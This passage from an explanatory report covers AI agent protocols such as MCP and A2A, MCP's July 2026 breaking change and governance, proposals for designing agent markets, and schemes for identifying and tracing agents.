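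An MCP request specifies an operation. For a tool call, it also specifies the tool and its inputs, such as the search term "otters". Requests use JSON-RPC, an older and more general format for requests between programs. The client, which is the program that runs the agent, also supplies its own name and version. This identifies the software but does not prove who is responsible for the agent. For permissions, MCP builds on OAuth, the web standard that lets people give one program access to their account with another. Servers, the programs that offer the tools, can label a tool as read-only or destructive, but these labels are only hints.

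A2A also builds on existing web standards. As Chan and colleagues note, its messages travel over HTTP, the protocol that browsers use. Each agent publishes a card that lists its skills and the login methods it accepts, so other agents know what they can ask it to do and how to get permission.

Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation in 2025. Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body under the Linux Foundation. The aim was vendor-neutral governance, according to the Model Context Protocol blog. Core maintainers set MCP's direction with help from working groups, and in April 2026 a senior engineer from Amazon Web Services joined the core maintainers. A foundation prevents one company from changing the rules alone, but companies that sell agents and cloud services still supply maintainers.

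MCP has spread quickly. The July 2026 release notes from Model Context Protocol (2026) report nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) says monthly downloads have quadrupled this year and lists over 950 MCP servers in Claude's own directory. Both sources promote the protocol, and downloads overstate the number of users because automated systems fetch the same kit repeatedly. Even so, MCP has clearly grown a great deal, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft support it. The evidence that A2A is widely used is weaker. Chan and colleagues mention Google's partnerships with large companies, which show support for the protocol but not how many agents use it.

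Nobody has observed lock-in for either protocol. MCP's history happened only once, so its success cannot show whether a fresh start would have led to a different standard. If all developers had valued A at 10 and B at 8, A would have won every time, regardless of chance. The claim that early protocol choices will constrain agents for decades is therefore a forecast based on the model and on older technologies.

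### A breaking change in a widely used protocol

In July 2026, MCP's maintainers changed a central part of its design. Previously, a client opened a session with a server and had to include the session number in every later request. This made large services harder to run, because either the client was tied to one copy of the server or all copies had to share a record of sessions. In the new version, each request contains everything the server needs, so any copy can answer it.

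The table uses the description of the changes that Model Context Protocol (2026) published ahead of the release.

| Part of MCP | Change in July 2026 | What existing users have to do |
|---|---|---|
| JSON-RPC tool call | Same basic form, with extra routing information | Add the new information |
| Opening exchange and session number | Removed | Rewrite code that depends on sessions |
| Long-running tasks, previously experimental | Moved to an optional extension and redesigned | Move to the new design |
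| Three older features, including logging | Marked for possible removal | Find replacements, with at least a year's notice |
| Error code for a missing resource | New number | Update code that checks for the old number |

A server that needs to remember something between requests, such as the contents of a shopping basket, can now give the model an ID to pass back with each later call. The maintainers say from experience, without giving measurements, that this often works better than a hidden session because the model can reason about the ID and use it with other tools. A technical change to a protocol can therefore alter what an agent sees and has to keep track of.

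The change is evidence against the strongest claims about lock-in, since it happened despite hundreds of millions of monthly downloads. One likely reason is that the maintainers updated the main software kits at the same time, so many developers could get most of the new code from a few sources, whereas independent networks have to adopt secure routing one by one. But publishing a new version does not guarantee that developers will adopt it, and according to the release notes, those who relied on session numbers will need to do some work to migrate.

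Message formats are usually the easier part to replace, because an adapter can translate between them if both carry the same information. An adapter cannot supply information that nobody recorded, such as proof of who authorised an agent. Adding that information later requires every party to start providing it. Reputations are also hard to move. Chan and colleagues compare them to a restaurant's Yelp profile, which the owner cannot transfer to Google. An agent with thousands of good ratings on one system would have to start again on another, even if an adapter translated its messages.

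MCP's new login rules show how a standard can add missing information in stages. The service that grants permission should now identify itself in its reply, and the client must check that identity before using the login code. This protects clients that use many servers from mixing them up. The maintainers expect a future version to require clients to reject replies without the identity. This gives services a reason to comply early, although the maintainers have not said which version will make the change or when.

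### Designing a market for agents

A protocol determines how agents communicate but not what they may trade or with whom. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, argue that people should design these market rules deliberately. They use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade, and classify such economies by their origin and their borders. The origin is intentional if people planned the economy and spontaneous if it grew out of widespread use. The borders are permeable if the sandbox economy and the human economy can affect each other, and impermeable if they cannot. The two features are independent, which gives four combinations.

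| Origin | Open borders | Closed borders |
|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous | Agents simply take part in the existing economy | Agents and people trade little because it is impractical |
| Planned | A supervised agent market that exchanges goods and money with the outside | A sealed market for experiments |

Tomašev and colleagues expect a spontaneous, open agent economy unless somebody intervenes. Their main worry is that a shock in such an economy could spread to people who never used an agent. They compare this to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading is thought to have caused a sudden collapse in share prices. They do not recommend sealing the agent economy off completely, because it would then be useless to people. One intermediate option is a separate currency for agents, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money.

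No single company or regulator controls how open the whole economy is. A marketplace that restricts outside trade may lose business to one that does not, so each has a reason to wait for the others to act first. Arthur's developers face the same problem when all would gain from moving to B but none gains from moving first.

Another early choice is how much money each agent starts with. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving every user's agent the same amount of currency to bid for shared resources, an idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. The result is fair in his sense if no user would prefer another's purchases and leftover money to their own. Suppose two agents start with 100 credits each, and one pays 60 for computing time while the other pays 70 for access to a dataset. This is fair if the first user prefers the computing time and 40 credits to the dataset and 30 credits, and the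 second prefers the reverse.

Agents with equal budgets can still differ in how well they bid. Tomašev and colleagues cite early evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals, and they warn of a feedback loop in which users spend the gains on even better agents. A single equal payment at the start would not stop this. They also mention renewing the credits regularly to keep up with changing priorities. This could also limit how far an early advantage accumulates, provided that users cannot buy more credits. People without agents would still need another way to take part.

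The proposal does not rest on any experiment comparing a planned agent economy with a spontaneous one. Its claims that a vast agent economy will emerge and that planned rules would make it safer are both forecasts. The pricing simulations offer some support for the idea that market rules matter, but some of the rules they tested worked less well than expected. Tomašev and colleagues therefore recommend small pilot projects, such as managing a campus's electricity or a city's delivery vehicles. A pilot can reveal faulty rules cheaply, but it may not predict what happens at full scale. In the naming games, for example, some groups of four favoured a different word from larger groups of the same agents.

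### Identity and the means to undo mistakes

Trade between strangers requires some way to establish who is responsible. Chan and colleagues propose "agent infrastructure", meaning shared systems outside the agents that shape how the agents interact. One part would link an agent to a person or company, much as a number plate links a car to its owner. A trusted body could keep this link private and reveal the identity only when the law requires it. A separate agent ID would identify each running copy of an agent and list its certificates, such as those for the tools it may use. Other parts would let people stop an agent's actions or reverse them.

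These proposals differ in how much they depend on early agreement. An agent ID is useful only if others recognise it, so a dominant company could shut out competitors by refusing to recognise their IDs. A company can benefit from a system that reverses its own agent's mistakes even if nobody else adopts it, so developers can experiment with such systems without committing everyone to one design. However, being able to reverse mistakes can make people less careful about preventing them.

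Tomašev and colleagues favour combining digitally signed credentials with identifiers that the agent or its owner controls and can take from one platform to another. For example, a marketplace could sign a record of an agent's successful sales, and a buyer elsewhere could check the signature. This would make it easier for the agent to leave that marketplace, but only if other marketplaces trusted the one that signed the record.

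*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to trace agents without registering all of them in advance. The method uses canaries, distinctive pieces of text that the company supplying the agent can detect and trace to an owner. Simple canaries worked almost perfectly in tests where nobody tried to evade them, and canaries based on meaning continued to work under attack. The method leaves more time to choose an identity system, but it depends on the supplier's cooperation. An agent that someone runs on their own computer may have no supplier that can trace it.

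Agreement on how to identify AI agents is still at an early stage. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra, 2026) made identity one of the protocol's priorities in August, and a working group at the Agentic AI Foundation is defining portable identities and rules for how one agent passes permissions to another. Neither effort has yet produced a universal standard.

### Early or late

In Arthur's model, a sponsor can change the outcome most easily at the start, when ten extra users matter, but that is also when the sponsor knows least about how people will use the standard. MCP's first designs for sessions and long-running tasks both needed major changes after developers had used them. A law requiring the 2025 version would have made those changes harder. Waiting also causes problems, because companies build on whatever is available, including its security flaws.

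The best time to decide depends on how hard a mistake would be to reverse. Developers can reasonably settle on a message format early, because an adapter or a new version can often correct it. Mistakes about identity are harder to correct. If a standard leaves out any way to verify who is responsible, every party may later have to change its system. If it requires a poor identity scheme, it may expose private information that nobody can make private again. A standard could reserve a place for verified identity from the start and let several schemes compete to fill it.

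MCP's maintainers have adopted a similar approach for new features. Developers can try them as optional extensions before the maintainers consider adding them to the core, and a proposed change to the core needs a matching test before it becomes final. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, MCP previously had no formal policy for removing features, so breaking changes could arrive without warning. Users now get at least twelve months' notice, but this means a known mistake can stay in the standard for at least a year. The Model Context Protocol roadmap now schedules the next version for the end of March 2027 instead of December 2026, and that version must still support the features marked for removal in July. It is too early to tell whether developers will stop using those features before the maintainers are free to remove them.
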